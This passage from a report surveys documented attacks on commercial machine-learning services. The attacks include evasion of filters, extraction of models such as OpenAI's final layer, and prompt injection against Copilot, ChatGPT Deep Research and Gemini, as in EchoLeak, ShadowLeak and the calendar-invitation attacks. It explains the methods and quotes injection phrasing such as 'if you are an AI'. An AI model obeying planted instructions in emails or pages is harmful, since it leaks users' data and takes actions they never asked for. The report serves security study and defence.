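where each x measures something such as matching words or incoming links, and each w is the weight of that signal. For a query like "cheap flights", hundreds of signals favour well-known travel sites, and a few extra clicks on another page make little difference. For "hiybbprqag" all the other signals are zero or nearly so. The click signal then decides the order even if its weight is tiny. That is why Microsoft could truthfully describe clicks as one input among a thousand while Google could move a page to the top with a handful of them.

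Cutts argued in *My thoughts on this week's debate* that Google used rare queries simply because they were the easiest way to test for a practice that it believed affected many kinds of search. He thought the experiment proved that clicks on Google fed into Bing's rankings, and that only Microsoft could say how much. This seems the fairest statement of the result. The test doesn't show that 20 people could have moved a page for a common query, or that Bing's improvement in October came from Google's results. Mehdi attributed the improvement to a large update that Microsoft had released that month.

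The record of this episode is unusually complete because Google, which planted the data, was eager to publish what it had done. But Google never found out why more than 90 of the queries had failed, and Microsoft didn't publish the weight of its click signal. Under the grades used in this report, the episode is an outside test, carried out by a competitor with a commercial reason to embarrass Microsoft.

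### The Christchurch video

On 15 March 2019 a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the shooting on Facebook Live. Facebook had two kinds of automatic defence that might have stopped the video. Classifiers looked for violent content in new material, and a matching system compared uploads with videos the company had already banned.

The classifiers missed the broadcast. Guy Rosen, a vice president at Facebook, gave the company's explanation a few days later in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*. He wrote that such a system needs thousands of examples of a given kind of content to learn from, and that footage like this was rare. Engineers also had to avoid flagging thousands of similar-looking but innocent video game streams. Fewer than 200 people watched live, and none of them reported it. The first report arrived 29 minutes after the broadcast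 began and 12 minutes after it ended, and the video had about 4,000 views before Facebook removed it.

Nothing in this account suggests that the gunman disguised the broadcast to fool the classifiers, so Facebook's machine learning failed for the first 29 minutes without anyone attacking it.

The attack on Facebook's defences came afterwards. Before the company knew about the video, someone had posted a link to a copy on 8chan, another anonymous message board. In the next 24 hours Facebook blocked more than 1.2 million copies at upload and removed about 300,000 more after they were posted. It identified over 800 visually distinct versions. The Jakarta Post's *Tech consortium flags more than 800 versions of New Zealand attack video* (2019) reports that a consortium of technology firms shared their digital fingerprints.

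A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of numbers that software computes from a file. The simplest kind changes completely when a single pixel moves, as Faculty's *The Christchurch attack changed how counter-terrorism thinks about online propaganda* explains, so even a trivial edit defeats it. Faculty sells AI systems, but that point is uncontroversial. Better fingerprints give similar pictures similar numbers. If h(x) is the fingerprint of a banned video and h(y) that of a new upload, the system blocks the upload when the distance between them is below a threshold:

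d(h(x), h(y)) < τ.

Cropping the picture, adding a border or filming a television screen from the side all increase the distance. Enough changes push a copy over the threshold τ, though a person would still recognise the video immediately. The company can raise τ to catch more altered copies, but it will then block more innocent videos too. It can also add each new version's fingerprint to the list, but only after someone has found that version. ITPro's *Facebook offers insight into how the NZ shooter video spread* describes how Facebook added such fingerprints and also began to match the soundtrack, because many screen recordings looked different but sounded the same.

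Shrinking, tilting or partly covering a picture can also defeat a classifier, because the result may no longer look enough like the violent footage in the training data.

Some of the people behind the 800 versions were hostile. Rosen described a core group who worked together to keep uploading versions edited to defeat detection. But he also described people who unintentionally made matching harder by filming their televisions, recording their screens or taking clips from news broadcasts. Some of them shared the video to condemn it. Faculty thought most of the versions that got through were probably deliberate manipulations, but Facebook published no breakdown, and Rosen's list of accidental causes gives reason to doubt this.

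The figures imply that Facebook caught about 80% of the known copies at upload. This calculation leaves out copies that Facebook never found, so the true share was lower by an unknown amount. The company also didn't publish how many people had seen the 300,000 copies before it removed them. Matching fingerprints doesn't necessarily involve machine learning, although the case often appears in discussions of AI. The deliberate evasion is well documented, but mostly against the matching system. The classifiers' best-documented failure didn't involve evasion.

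### What the companies' yearly totals count

Google and Amazon publish far larger numbers every year. Google blocked or removed more than 8.3 billion ads and suspended more than 24.9 million advertiser accounts in 2025, according to its *2025 Ads Safety Report*. Of these, 602 million ads and 4 million accounts were associated with scams, according to Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before people ever see them*. Google credits its Gemini models with catching malicious ads even when they are "designed to evade detection", but it doesn't report how many ads were designed that way.

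Amazon uses machine learning models to detect fake product reviews. The models look at signs such as a reviewer's links to other accounts, sign-in activity and past reviews, and human investigators handle doubtful cases. Amazon reported stopping more than 200 million suspected fake reviews in 2020. It later reported stopping more than 200 million in 2022 and more than 275 million in 2024. For 2025, it gave only "hundreds of millions" in a figure released in April 2026 (Telangana Today, *Amazon blocks millions of fake reviews, seizes 15 million counterfeit products*, 2026).

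These totals make it very likely that people constantly try to get past the companies' filters, and fake reviewers have a clear reason to look like genuine customers. But the totals count the times a company acted, not the number of attacks. Google's total may include ads from advertisers who misunderstood a rule and weren't trying to deceive anyone, and a single fraudster who submits the same ad 10,000 times may add 10,000 to it. Amazon's count of blocked fakes includes any honest reviews that it blocked by mistake.

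Google's figures for 2024 and 2025 show that such counts can be a poor measure of what attackers do. The number of blocked ads rose by 63%, according to EMARKETER's *Google deploys Gemini to tighten ad enforcement while protecting legitimate advertisers*, while suspended accounts fell by 36%, from 39.2 million to 24.9 million. Used as measures of hostile activity, the two figures would lead to opposite conclusions. PPC Land reported Google's explanation that Gemini allowed it to target suspensions more precisely. A Google executive also told EMARKETER that wrongful suspensions had fallen by 80%, so the earlier totals must have included many innocent advertisers. Google also changed its advertising policies 35 times during 2025, and a new rule can immediately increase the number of violations.

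Nor can anyone calculate from these figures how often attackers succeed. If B is the number of hostile attempts that a filter blocks and M the number it misses, the attackers' success rate is

M / (B + M).

The companies publish something like B but not M, which they don't fully know themselves. Suppose, generously, that all 8.3 billion ads were hostile. Attackers then succeeded about 1% of the time if Google missed another 83 million, and half the time if it missed another 8.3 billion. Google would publish the same total in either case.

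Google's claim to have stopped over 99% of bad ads before anyone saw them doesn't fill this gap. The percentage covers only the 8.3 billion ads that Google eventually caught, and people may have seen up to 83 million of those before Google removed them. EMARKETER's summary made the much stronger claim that Google stopped 99% of all ads that broke the rules. Amazon has been more direct about the limits of its own filter. In its account of the 2020 figures, it conceded that it may miss some fake reviews and asked customers and sellers to report them.

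A company could estimate M by having trained people check a random sample of the ads or reviews that its filter had let through. The estimate would still miss fakes that fooled the checkers. It would also count deliberate evasion together with ordinary rule-breaking unless the checkers recorded whether someone had altered the item to get past the filter.

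## What have researchers shown against these companies' live services?

Researchers who test a service from outside know exactly what they sent, so they can count the service's errors, which the companies' yearly totals leave out. Apart from tests of AI assistants, most published tests involve either evasion or model extraction.

### Three Google services in six weeks

Between 24 February and 7 April 2017, Hossein Hosseini, Radha Poovendran and their colleagues at the University of Washington tested three Google services. Each had a demonstration page where anyone could choose an input and see the model's output. The researchers used simple methods and knew nothing about the models' design.

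Google and its sister organisation Jigsaw built Perspective to score how "toxic" a comment is, so that publishers can find abuse quickly. In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) took nine phrases from Perspective's website that scored between 79% and 91%. When they misspelled the insulting words, or put dots or spaces between the letters, the scores fell to between 2% and 20%. Writing "st.upid" for "stupid" lowered one phrase's score from 86% to 2%. Adding "not" had much less effect. "It's not stupid and wrong" still scored 83%, six points below the original insult.

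The researchers tried different spellings until one worked, but they found Perspective fairly robust to random misspellings. So a patient user could get an insult past it, though an ordinary typing error might not be enough.

Perspective's developers had already described it as early research, and they kept changing it. According to *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020), it improved greatly in its first three years in response to criticism. Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins tested it with a new set of sentences after a later update and still found "troubling shortcomings" (*Critical Perspectives*, 2023). The service will close on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw gives falling demand for a separate tool as one reason in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

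Google's Cloud Video Intelligence labels the contents of videos so that people can search them. In *Deceiving Google's Cloud Video Intelligence API Built for Summarizing Videos*, Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017) inserted a still picture once every two seconds (one frame in 50, at 25 frames per second) into three of Google's sample videos. They tried four pictures in each video, and in all 12 cases the service labelled only the picture. When they put a picture of a car in a film about animals, the top label was "Audi", at 98% confidence. The trick worked at different frame rates, so the service was probably analysing only a few frames per second. In a follow-up, *Attacking Automatic Video Analysis Algorithms* (2017), the group found the labels highly accurate on a range of unaltered videos, so general inaccuracy doesn't explain the result.

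Google's Cloud Vision service labels what is in a picture. In *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise* (Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran, 2017), the researchers set randomly chosen colour values to their minimum or maximum, which makes a picture look sprinkled with salt and pepper. They started with 5% of the values and added 5% at a time until every label was wrong. Across 100 pictures, they had to change 14.25% of the values on average, which took about three attempts per picture, and changing 35% worked on all of them. To hide a face from the service, they had to change 23.8% on average.

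People could still recognise the pictures, though they would also see the noise. Cameras and poor connections also produce this kind of noise, so the error, like the one with the tilted fire truck, can happen without an attacker. When the researchers ran a standard noise filter over the pictures first, Cloud Vision gave mostly the same labels as for the originals.

### Skiers labelled as a dog

An attacker who adds random noise to an image can make a model wrong but can't choose the wrong answer. To get a particular label, he has to know which changes to the pixels make the model more likely to give it. He can calculate this directly if he has a copy of the model. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) showed how to estimate it without a copy, using a service's answers.

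Let F(x) be the score that the service gives picture x for the label the attacker wants. He makes n copies of the picture, adds a different random pattern δᵢ to each at a low strength σ, and asks for their scores. The direction in which F rises fastest is then approximately

∇F(x) ≈ (1/σn) Σ δᵢF(x + σδᵢ).

This sum gives more weight to patterns that raised the score than to patterns that lowered it. The attacker changes the picture slightly in the direction of the sum and repeats the process.

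Cloud Vision made this harder because it gave scores for only a few labels, and "dog" was not among them for a photograph of skiers. The researchers therefore started from a photograph of a dog and gradually blended in the skiers, adjusting the picture at each step so that "dog" stayed on the list. The final picture looked like the skiers, but Cloud Vision labelled it "dog" with a score of 91%.

They don't report how many queries this took, but they did count queries in attacks on a local copy of Inception-v3, the Google-designed classifier in the fire truck study. When they limited themselves to the top label and its score, the attack succeeded on 93.6% of 1,000 pictures, with a median of 49,624 queries. That many queries would cost about $120 at the price they quote for Clarifai, another company's image service. With only the top label and no score, the median rose to 2.7 million. They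 let each pixel change twice as much on Google's service as in these trials, which suggests that the real target was harder.

Google has changed Cloud Vision since the experiments of 2017 and 2018, so they are poor evidence about the version it sells now. *Countering Inconsistent Labelling by Google's Vision API for Rotated Images* (2019) reports that the service had become more robust to altered inputs within a few years, but that rotating a picture could still produce wrong labels.

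### YouTube's copyright filter

Content ID compares videos uploaded to YouTube with a library of copyrighted works. Like the matching system Facebook used after the Christchurch attack, it relies on fingerprints, but people who want to evade it often have a financial motive. In *Adversarial Attacks on Copyright Detection Systems*, Saadatpanah, Shafahi and Goldstein (2019) tested Content ID with 30-second clips of the hits "Signed, Sealed, Delivered" by Stevie Wonder and "Tik Tok" by Kesha.

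Google keeps the design of Content ID secret, so the researchers built a stand-in from the published method of Shazam, an app that recognises songs. Shazam's method measures how loud each frequency is at each moment and keeps only the peaks, whose positions form the fingerprint. The attack looks for a change δ to the song x that moves the peaks:

minimise J(x + δ, x), with no point of the sound wave changing by more than ε.

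J is large when the altered song still has peaks near those of the original. The researchers minimised J on their stand-in, then uploaded the altered song to YouTube. An attacker only needs to be able to upload a file. This is easier than the birdsong attack in one respect, because the sound never has to pass through a loudspeaker and a microphone.

Content ID recognised both original songs and missed the altered versions. But fooling it required an ε of 0.10, a tenth of the full range of the sound wave, and the researchers call the changes "quite noticeable". AudioTag, a free song-recognition site, failed at an ε of 0.03, a change listeners would not easily notice. The researchers suspect that AudioTag's design resembles their stand-in. They notified the affected parties before publishing.

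Two songs are a small sample, but Saadatpanah and colleagues give a general reason to expect weaknesses in such filters. Nearly everything people upload is legitimate, so a copyright filter has to flag only strong matches, and a partly altered song may not match strongly enough. In their control test, random noise roughly three times as strong as the calculated changes also hid the songs from Content ID, so a pirate willing to accept bad sound would not have needed to calculate anything.

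### How answers reveal a model

Copying a model is easiest to understand with a very small one. Suppose a lender scores applicants by two numbers, x₁ and x₂, using the formula

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b.

An outsider doesn't know the weights w₁ and w₂ or the intercept b, but he can ask for the score of any applicant he invents, and he asks about three of them.

| x₁ | x₂ | Score | What he learns |
|---|---|---|---|
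| 0 | 0 | 5 | b = 5 |
| 1 | 0 | 8 | w₁ = 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | w₂ = −2 |

He can now work out for himself that an applicant with x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 1 will score 3×4 − 2×1 + 5 = 15.

A linear model with d inputs has d weights and one intercept, so d + 1 exact answers determine it if the queries are independent, meaning that no answer follows from the others. If the outsider's third query had been x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0, he could have predicted the score of 11 from the first two answers and would have learned nothing about w₂.

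Commercial services often return a probability instead of a raw score. Logistic regression, a common method for yes-or-no predictions, turns a score s into a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Anyone can reverse this step with s = ln(p/(1 − p)), so a probability of 88.1% corresponds to a score of about 2. Rounding makes the copy less accurate. If the service rounded 99.3% to 99%, the attacker would calculate a score of 4.60 instead of 4.95.

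Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, found that the services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft all returned very precise probabilities. They tested the attack on Amazon's service, which trained models on data that customers uploaded. Customers could query these models but not download them. The researchers copied a model that recognised handwritten digits with 650 queries in 70 seconds. The model had 64 inputs and ten possible answers, and each answer had its own weights and intercept, which made 10 × (64 + 1) = 650 unknowns. A second model, trained on a public dataset about adults, took 1,485 queries and 149 seconds. Both copies agreed with the originals on every input the researchers tried. The NIST taxonomy's remark that a perfect copy is impossible seems too strong for models this simple.

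Tramèr and colleagues attacked only models they had trained in their own Amazon accounts. The test shows that Amazon's interface would have let an outsider copy a customer's model of this type, though no customer's model was copied. The researchers reported the attack to the affected services in February 2016.

The low cost could undermine a business that charges for predictions. At Google's minimum price of $0.50 per 1,000 queries, copying one of the researchers' two-answer logistic models would have cost less than ten cents, after which the copier could make unlimited free predictions. Returning only the answer, without a probability, slows the attack but does not stop it. The researchers still made copies that agreed with the original on more than 99% of possible inputs, using up to 100 times as many queries.

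### Imitating Google's and Microsoft's translators

An attacker can imitate a large translation model without recovering its parameters. In 2020, Eric Wallace, Mitchell Stern and Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, did this with Google Translate, Microsoft's Bing Translator and Systran Translate. According to Microsoft and MITRE's *Case Studies Page*, they sent sentences to the public services and trained their own model on the translations they got back. Its translations were nearly as good as those of the commercial systems.

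They then used their imitation model to prepare an evasion attack, as in the Proofpoint case. They found sentences that made the imitation fail and entered them on the real websites of Google and Systran. The sentences made chosen words change, whole sentences disappear and vulgar words appear in the translations. The summary doesn't include such results for Bing, the number of queries, the cost or any company response.

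### One layer of OpenAI's language models

An imitation may work well without revealing anything about the original's parameters. But in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered some of the actual parameters of commercial language models. The 14 authors included Florian Tramèr, who had led the Amazon test. Nine of the 14 worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI.

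A language model condenses its input text into a list of h hidden numbers. Its last layer, a matrix W, turns them into a score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, which may have 100,000 entries. Each list of scores is therefore a weighted sum of the same h lists, the columns of W. If h were 1, every list of scores would be a multiple of the same list, so a model that produced (2, −1, 3) could later produce (4, −2, 6) but not (2, 5, 0).

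An outsider can use this to find h by sending many different prompts, collecting the lists of scores, and counting how many are independent of one another. The collected scores form a matrix Q = W·H, where H holds the hidden numbers for each prompt. The rank of Q (the number of independent lists) can't exceed h, and once he has sent enough prompts, the count stops rising at h. He can also recover W from the same scores, apart from an unknown h × h matrix that mixes its columns.

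OpenAI never published the full lists of scores, but its interface reported the probabilities of the five most likely words and let customers raise or lower the scores of words they chose. The researchers could reconstruct the whole list by raising a few words at a time into the top five. They did this with five models in early 2024, with OpenAI's permission.

| OpenAI model | Hidden size h | Cost of finding h | Cost of recovering W |
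|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

Finding h took up to 2 million queries for ada and up to 40 million for each of the two gpt-3.5-turbo models, so a limit on the number of queries might have stopped an attacker even though the price was low.

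OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were exactly right. This is unusually strong evidence, because outsiders can rarely check their results against the real model. Carlini and colleagues write that both parts of the attack worked on all five models, but according to the notes to their results, they didn't extract W from the last three, to keep the weights secure.

Their summary also names Google's PaLM-2 as a model from which the attack can extract information, but the researchers report extractions only from OpenAI's models, the only ones for which they got permission in advance. The published evidence about Google is that its interface offered the features the attack needs and that the company made changes after the researchers reported the problem. OpenAI also made changes, and both companies either blocked the attack or made it more expensive. The researchers had calculated, for example,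 that the attack would cost ten times as much if customers couldn't adjust scores and see probabilities in the same query.

Carlini and colleagues see no immediate practical use for the recovered layer and no obvious way to reach the other layers. A competitor who wants a model's abilities would probably do better to train a new model on the original's answers. The researchers published their work partly because criminals might find the same weakness. That worry was reasonable, since another research group discovered the weakness independently at about the same time.

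### Microsoft's attacks on its own products

The *Case Studies Page* also lists two red-team exercises by Microsoft. Each entry consists of a few sentences and gives its source as "None".

In one exercise, two Microsoft teams set out to disrupt an internal service on Azure, the company's cloud platform. They used a valid account to find the model file and the training data, then searched offline for inputs the model would get wrong. Sending these inputs to the running service helped them disrupt it. In the other exercise, Microsoft's red team attacked a new product for running AI at the "edge", meaning on devices near the user instead of in a data centre. The team queried a publicly available version of the product's model, using a program that kept adjusting a picture, in ways a person would not notice, until the model misread it. The same picture then fooled the product.

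The Azure exercise depended on an ordinary access control failure. An outsider would first have needed a working account with access to the model file, and Microsoft doesn't explain how its team got one. The edge exercise is more worrying because anyone could have obtained the public version of the model.

These accounts of two successful exercises are probably accurate, though they supported Microsoft's effort to persuade other companies to take such attacks seriously. Microsoft doesn't name the products, give dates or success rates, or say whether it fixed the problems. MITRE gave no more detail about its own exercise, in which its red team used a specially designed physical patch to make an unnamed vendor's commercial face identification service mistake one person for another.

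### Hidden characters, in tests and in crime

Unicode, the standard that computers use to store text, includes characters that have no width. If someone puts one in the middle of a word, a reader will see no difference, but it can affect a model in the same way as the dot in "st.upid". Software has to turn the word into numbers before a model can process it, and the extra character can change those numbers or make the word unrecognisable.

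*Fall of Giants* (2021) identifies 24 characters that an attacker can hide in text. The researchers hid such characters in hateful tweets and, according to the paper's abstract, deceived commercial text services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues studied similar imperceptible attacks on language software in *Bad Characters* (2021). In *Boosting Big Brother*, a later paper on search engines, Boucher, Pajola and colleagues found that text with unusual encodings let them control the results for particular queries on Google and Bing.

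Tests like these prove that a method worked on a certain date, but not that criminals use it. Whether criminals use it depends on what they could gain and whether they have an easier way to get it, and researchers' success rates don't measure either.

There is evidence that criminals have used hidden characters. In late 2018 the security company Avanan found phishing emails aimed at users of Microsoft's Office 365. *Fall of Giants* recounts that the attackers had put zero-width characters in the middle of malicious links, and that Microsoft's defences missed them. The paper, whose authors believed they were the first to study such characters as an attack on machine learning, appeared more than two years later. But the account doesn't specify whether the defence that failed was a trained model or a fixed rule for recognising bad links, so even this case is not clearly an attack on machine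 learning.

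## How have AI assistants built on language models been misled?

Through prompt injection, a stranger's email can mislead an AI assistant that reads messages on its owner's behalf.

### How a stranger's text becomes a command

A language model writes its answer one word or word fragment at a time. At each step it estimates

P(w | s, u, d),

the probability that w comes next. Here s is the developer's standing instructions, u is the user's request, and d is the material that the software has fetched to help with the request, such as emails or web pages. Since all three reach the model as one text, a sentence like "answer in French" can make French words more likely to follow whether it is in u or in d.

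Databases have a similar weakness, but programmers can largely prevent it by sending commands and data separately. Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak* that developers can't check ordinary language as strictly, because it has no fixed structure. Developers can label outside text and tell the model not to obey it, which makes the mistake less common but doesn't rule it out. Gavish (2026) wrote in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that this "is not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on."

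When an assistant can reach private data, an attacker needs only a way to get it out. A picture can provide one even if the assistant can't send email, because an app that displays a picture stored on someone else's server has to request it, and that request can carry data. An assistant that controls a calendar or a door lock can do damage without leaking anything.

### EchoLeak and ShadowLeak

*Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that can search an employee's emails, messages and files. A phishing email could make Copilot find sensitive information in the inbox and hide it in a link, which sent the information to the attacker if the user clicked. The flaw was discovered and reported to Microsoft in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it that July.

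In January 2025 the security firm Aim Security found an attack on Copilot, called EchoLeak, that did not require the user to click anything. It began with an email that looked like normal business correspondence but contained instructions for Copilot. When the recipient later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve this email along with internal documents, follow the instructions, and put confidential details into the web address of an image. The app requested the image automatically, which sent the details to the attacker's server. Anything Copilot could read for that employee might leak this way.

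Microsoft already had defences against such attacks, including a classifier trained to recognise injected instructions, a filter for outside links, and a list of sites the app could load pictures from. Aim Security got past all three. The classifier is itself a machine learning system, so evading it is a separate example of misleading one.

Aim Security reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. Both companies made it public on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). These scores rate how bad an attack could be and are not evidence that one took place.

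Microsoft said it knew of no hostile use of EchoLeak. The full title of Reddy and Gujral's paper calls it the "first real-world" exploit of its kind, but only the product was real-world, since the attackers were outside researchers running a test. Microsoft's statement is the only public evidence about whether its customers were attacked, and outsiders couldn't search its logs. A lack of complaints would prove little, since a victim might have seen nothing worse than a broken picture.

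ShadowLeak was a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that can browse the web and, if the user allows it, read a Gmail account. Invisible text in an email instructed the agent to find sensitive data in the inbox and visit a web address containing that data. The request came from the service's computers, so the user's browser and an employer's monitoring software might have no record of it. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cautions that the episode is not evidence of attacks on real victims.

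### Calendar invitations and Google's Gemini

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) tested three Google assistants: Gemini on the web, Gemini on a phone, and Google Assistant. They hid instructions in the titles of calendar invitations, and in emails and shared documents. The attack began when the user asked an ordinary question, such as what was on their calendar that week.

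In the demonstrations, Google Assistant read abuse aloud, and Gemini deleted an appointment, turned on a boiler and the lights, and opened the windows. On an Android phone, Gemini joined a Zoom meeting and streamed video of the user to the attacker. Other scenarios revealed the user's location or sent out details of their emails and meetings.

Google had tried to prevent a calendar entry from opening a window in a user's home. Gemini uses separate agents for different tasks, including one for the calendar and another for home devices, and only a central model can start the home agent. But the central model reads the calendar agent's output, which included an event title containing the planted instruction, so the instruction reached the model that could start the home agent.

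Nassi and colleagues attacked only their own accounts. They list 14 attack scenarios in five classes, though for one class, the poisoning of Gemini's long-term memory, they relied on a demonstration in someone else's blog post. They also rated how likely each attack was by averaging six scores from 0 to 3, and nearly all the attacks had the same scores.

| Factor | What the attack needs | Score |
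|---|---|---|
| Equipment | A laptop | 3 |
| Expertise | A computing graduate | 2 |
| Opportunity | Any time | 3 |
| Knowledge | The victim's email address | 2 |
| Preparation | Less than a day | 3 |
| Victim's part | A common request to the assistant | 2 |

The six factors average 15/6 = 2.5, and anything from 2.4 upwards counts as "very likely". Combining likelihood with possible harm, the researchers rated 73% of the threats as high to critical risks. But all six factors describe how easy an attack is, not whether anyone wants to carry it out or has ever tried, so "very likely" here is not a forecast. The ratings do support the researchers' main argument that attacks on live AI products require neither expensive hardware nor inside knowledge.

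The researchers reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to prepare its defences. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (13 June 2025) listed calendar invitations among the places where attackers may hide such instructions. By 26 June, Google had told the researchers that it now asked users to confirm sensitive actions, handled web addresses more strictly, and used classifiers to detect injected prompts. Google described the techniques as "theoretical", although the researchers had recorded videos of the attacks against its live products. The statement at the front of the paper doesn't mention whether Google had found any hostile use.

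### Companies that plant recommendations

Most evidence of attempts to mislead assistants outside tests involves businesses promoting themselves. Many websites have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the visitor's own assistant with a request already typed in. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported that some of these requests also included an instruction to remember the company behind the website as a trusted source.

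Copilot, ChatGPT and other assistants can store facts about a user and use them in later conversations. If the instruction gets into this memory, a single click could affect what the assistant recommends weeks afterwards. The instruction is harder to filter than a hidden sentence in an email because it arrives as the user's own request, so a developer who labels all outside text as untrusted might not label it.

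Microsoft examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts of this type from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health and finance. All 31 companies were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. Promoters advertised free tools for making the buttons as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

These count as hostile incidents under the report's definition because the companies wanted to gain from biasing other people's assistants, though "hostile" may seem too strong for a recipe site that wants more visitors. The 50 prompts were attempts, and Microsoft did not publish how many people clicked the links or how many memories or recommendations changed. It did give customers a search for finding employees who had clicked such links. Microsoft acknowledged that the method worked better on some assistants than on others, and that in several cases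 the behaviour could no longer be reproduced. Its post also includes an example, clearly labelled as hypothetical, of a finance chief who commits millions to a cloud supplier on a poisoned assistant's advice.

The OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an entry in its public monitor of AI incidents, gives a figure of "over 50 companies". This seems to be the number of prompts, misreported as the number of companies in a summary that the monitor marks as AI-generated.

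### Hidden instructions on the open web

In April 2026 Google published the results of a much broader search. It scanned Common Crawl, a public archive of monthly snapshots that each cover 2 to 3 billion web pages. Software first looked for familiar phrases such as "if you are an AI". Google then used Gemini to classify each suspicious passage by its purpose and whether it belonged on the page, and people checked the results. These extra steps were necessary because most matches were harmless, including many articles about prompt injection.

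Many of the remaining cases were mild. Some site owners played pranks, such as telling assistants to change their tone. Others asked assistants to include certain context in summaries, recommended their own business, or tried to keep AI agents away. One lured agents to a page that never finished loading.

Google found only a small number of attempts to steal data, and the example it published was a site owner's experiment. Several sites contained commands to delete files on a user's computer, but Google thought these were unlikely to work. It did not find significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. It also did not report any case of an assistant following the malicious instructions.

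The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave only the percentage, so the rise could have been from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. The growth may still be real, and Google expects more of it because agents can now do more, which makes them more valuable targets.

The scan left out a lot. Common Crawl omits most social media, and a search for familiar phrases misses unfamiliar ones. The scan also didn't cover private emails, calendar invitations or shared files, which the researchers used to attack Copilot and Gemini in their tests. A skilled thief who wanted one company's documents would have little reason to post instructions on a public page. Google's results are therefore good evidence that crude attempts are common on websites, but weak evidence about targeted theft.

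Some press coverage wrongly reported the attempts as successes. AI News (2026) reported that web pages "are actively hijacking enterprise AI agents", and attributed this to Google's researchers. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* more accurately described the pages as traps waiting for an agent to read them. It also covered a report that the security firm Forcepoint published the same week.

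Hidden instructions can also target the AI that a company uses to protect itself. Cloudflare, which runs infrastructure for many websites, lets customers run small programs on its network. In March 2026 it found some that contained text meant to influence the AI models it uses to detect malicious code, according to Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026). It then added similar text to its own samples to measure the effect on various language models. The programs it found are evidence that attackers have tried to mislead a defence in use, but its experiments can't show how often real attackers succeed.

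### Planted facts

A web page can mislead an assistant without giving it any instructions. The BBC reporter Thomas Germain tested this in 2026 by publishing an article on his own website called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs", which included results from a contest in South Dakota. He had received a tip that people all over the internet were manipulating AI answers this easily, he said in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. The work took him about 20 minutes, and ChatGPT and Google's Gemini soon presented him as an accomplished hot dog eater, according to Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything*.

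Gizmodo also noted that hardly anyone had searched for the subject, so one page could easily dominate the results. Google's engineers had exploited the same weakness in Bing with the nonsense query "hiybbprqag". Germain's outside test doesn't show that one blog post could change the answer to a popular question, like which phone to buy. But plenty of useful questions are nearly as obscure, such as which roofer to hire in a small town.

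Propaganda is a more serious use of the method. The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites aimed at 49 countries, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The sites mostly republish content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten leading chatbots. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time.

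According to The Daily Declaration (2025), the audit tested chatbots including ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI on 15 false stories. One question was "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", which presupposes that he did. NewsGuard concluded that the network was deliberately getting its claims into the material that chatbots retrieve.

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues objected that NewsGuard had not published all its questions or its rules for judging the answers. They thought the questions were too obscure and were designed to get past safety filters. They also accused NewsGuard of counting answers that mentioned a false claim only to flag it as disinformation.

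On 22 April 2025, researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok, asking each chatbot every question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) cited a Pravda site, and only four of those used the site to support a falsehood.

Three of the 13 questions concerned false claims that the press had already widely debunked, which might have made the test too easy. But five came from NewsGuard's report, which produced 5 × 32 = 160 answers in this test. Even if all 21 false answers were among them, the rate for NewsGuard's questions would be 13%, far below 33%. The two results are still hard to compare because NewsGuard tested more chatbots, several of them less well known, and the critics' 416 answers came from only 13 questions.

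NewsGuard's audits also use three styles of question: innocent, leading and "malign actor". The last imitates someone who wants help with propaganda. A chatbot that complies has shown weak safeguards against misuse, but it hasn't necessarily been misled by planted web pages. The 24% figure for Pravda claims in NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) includes cases where the chatbot failed to respond.

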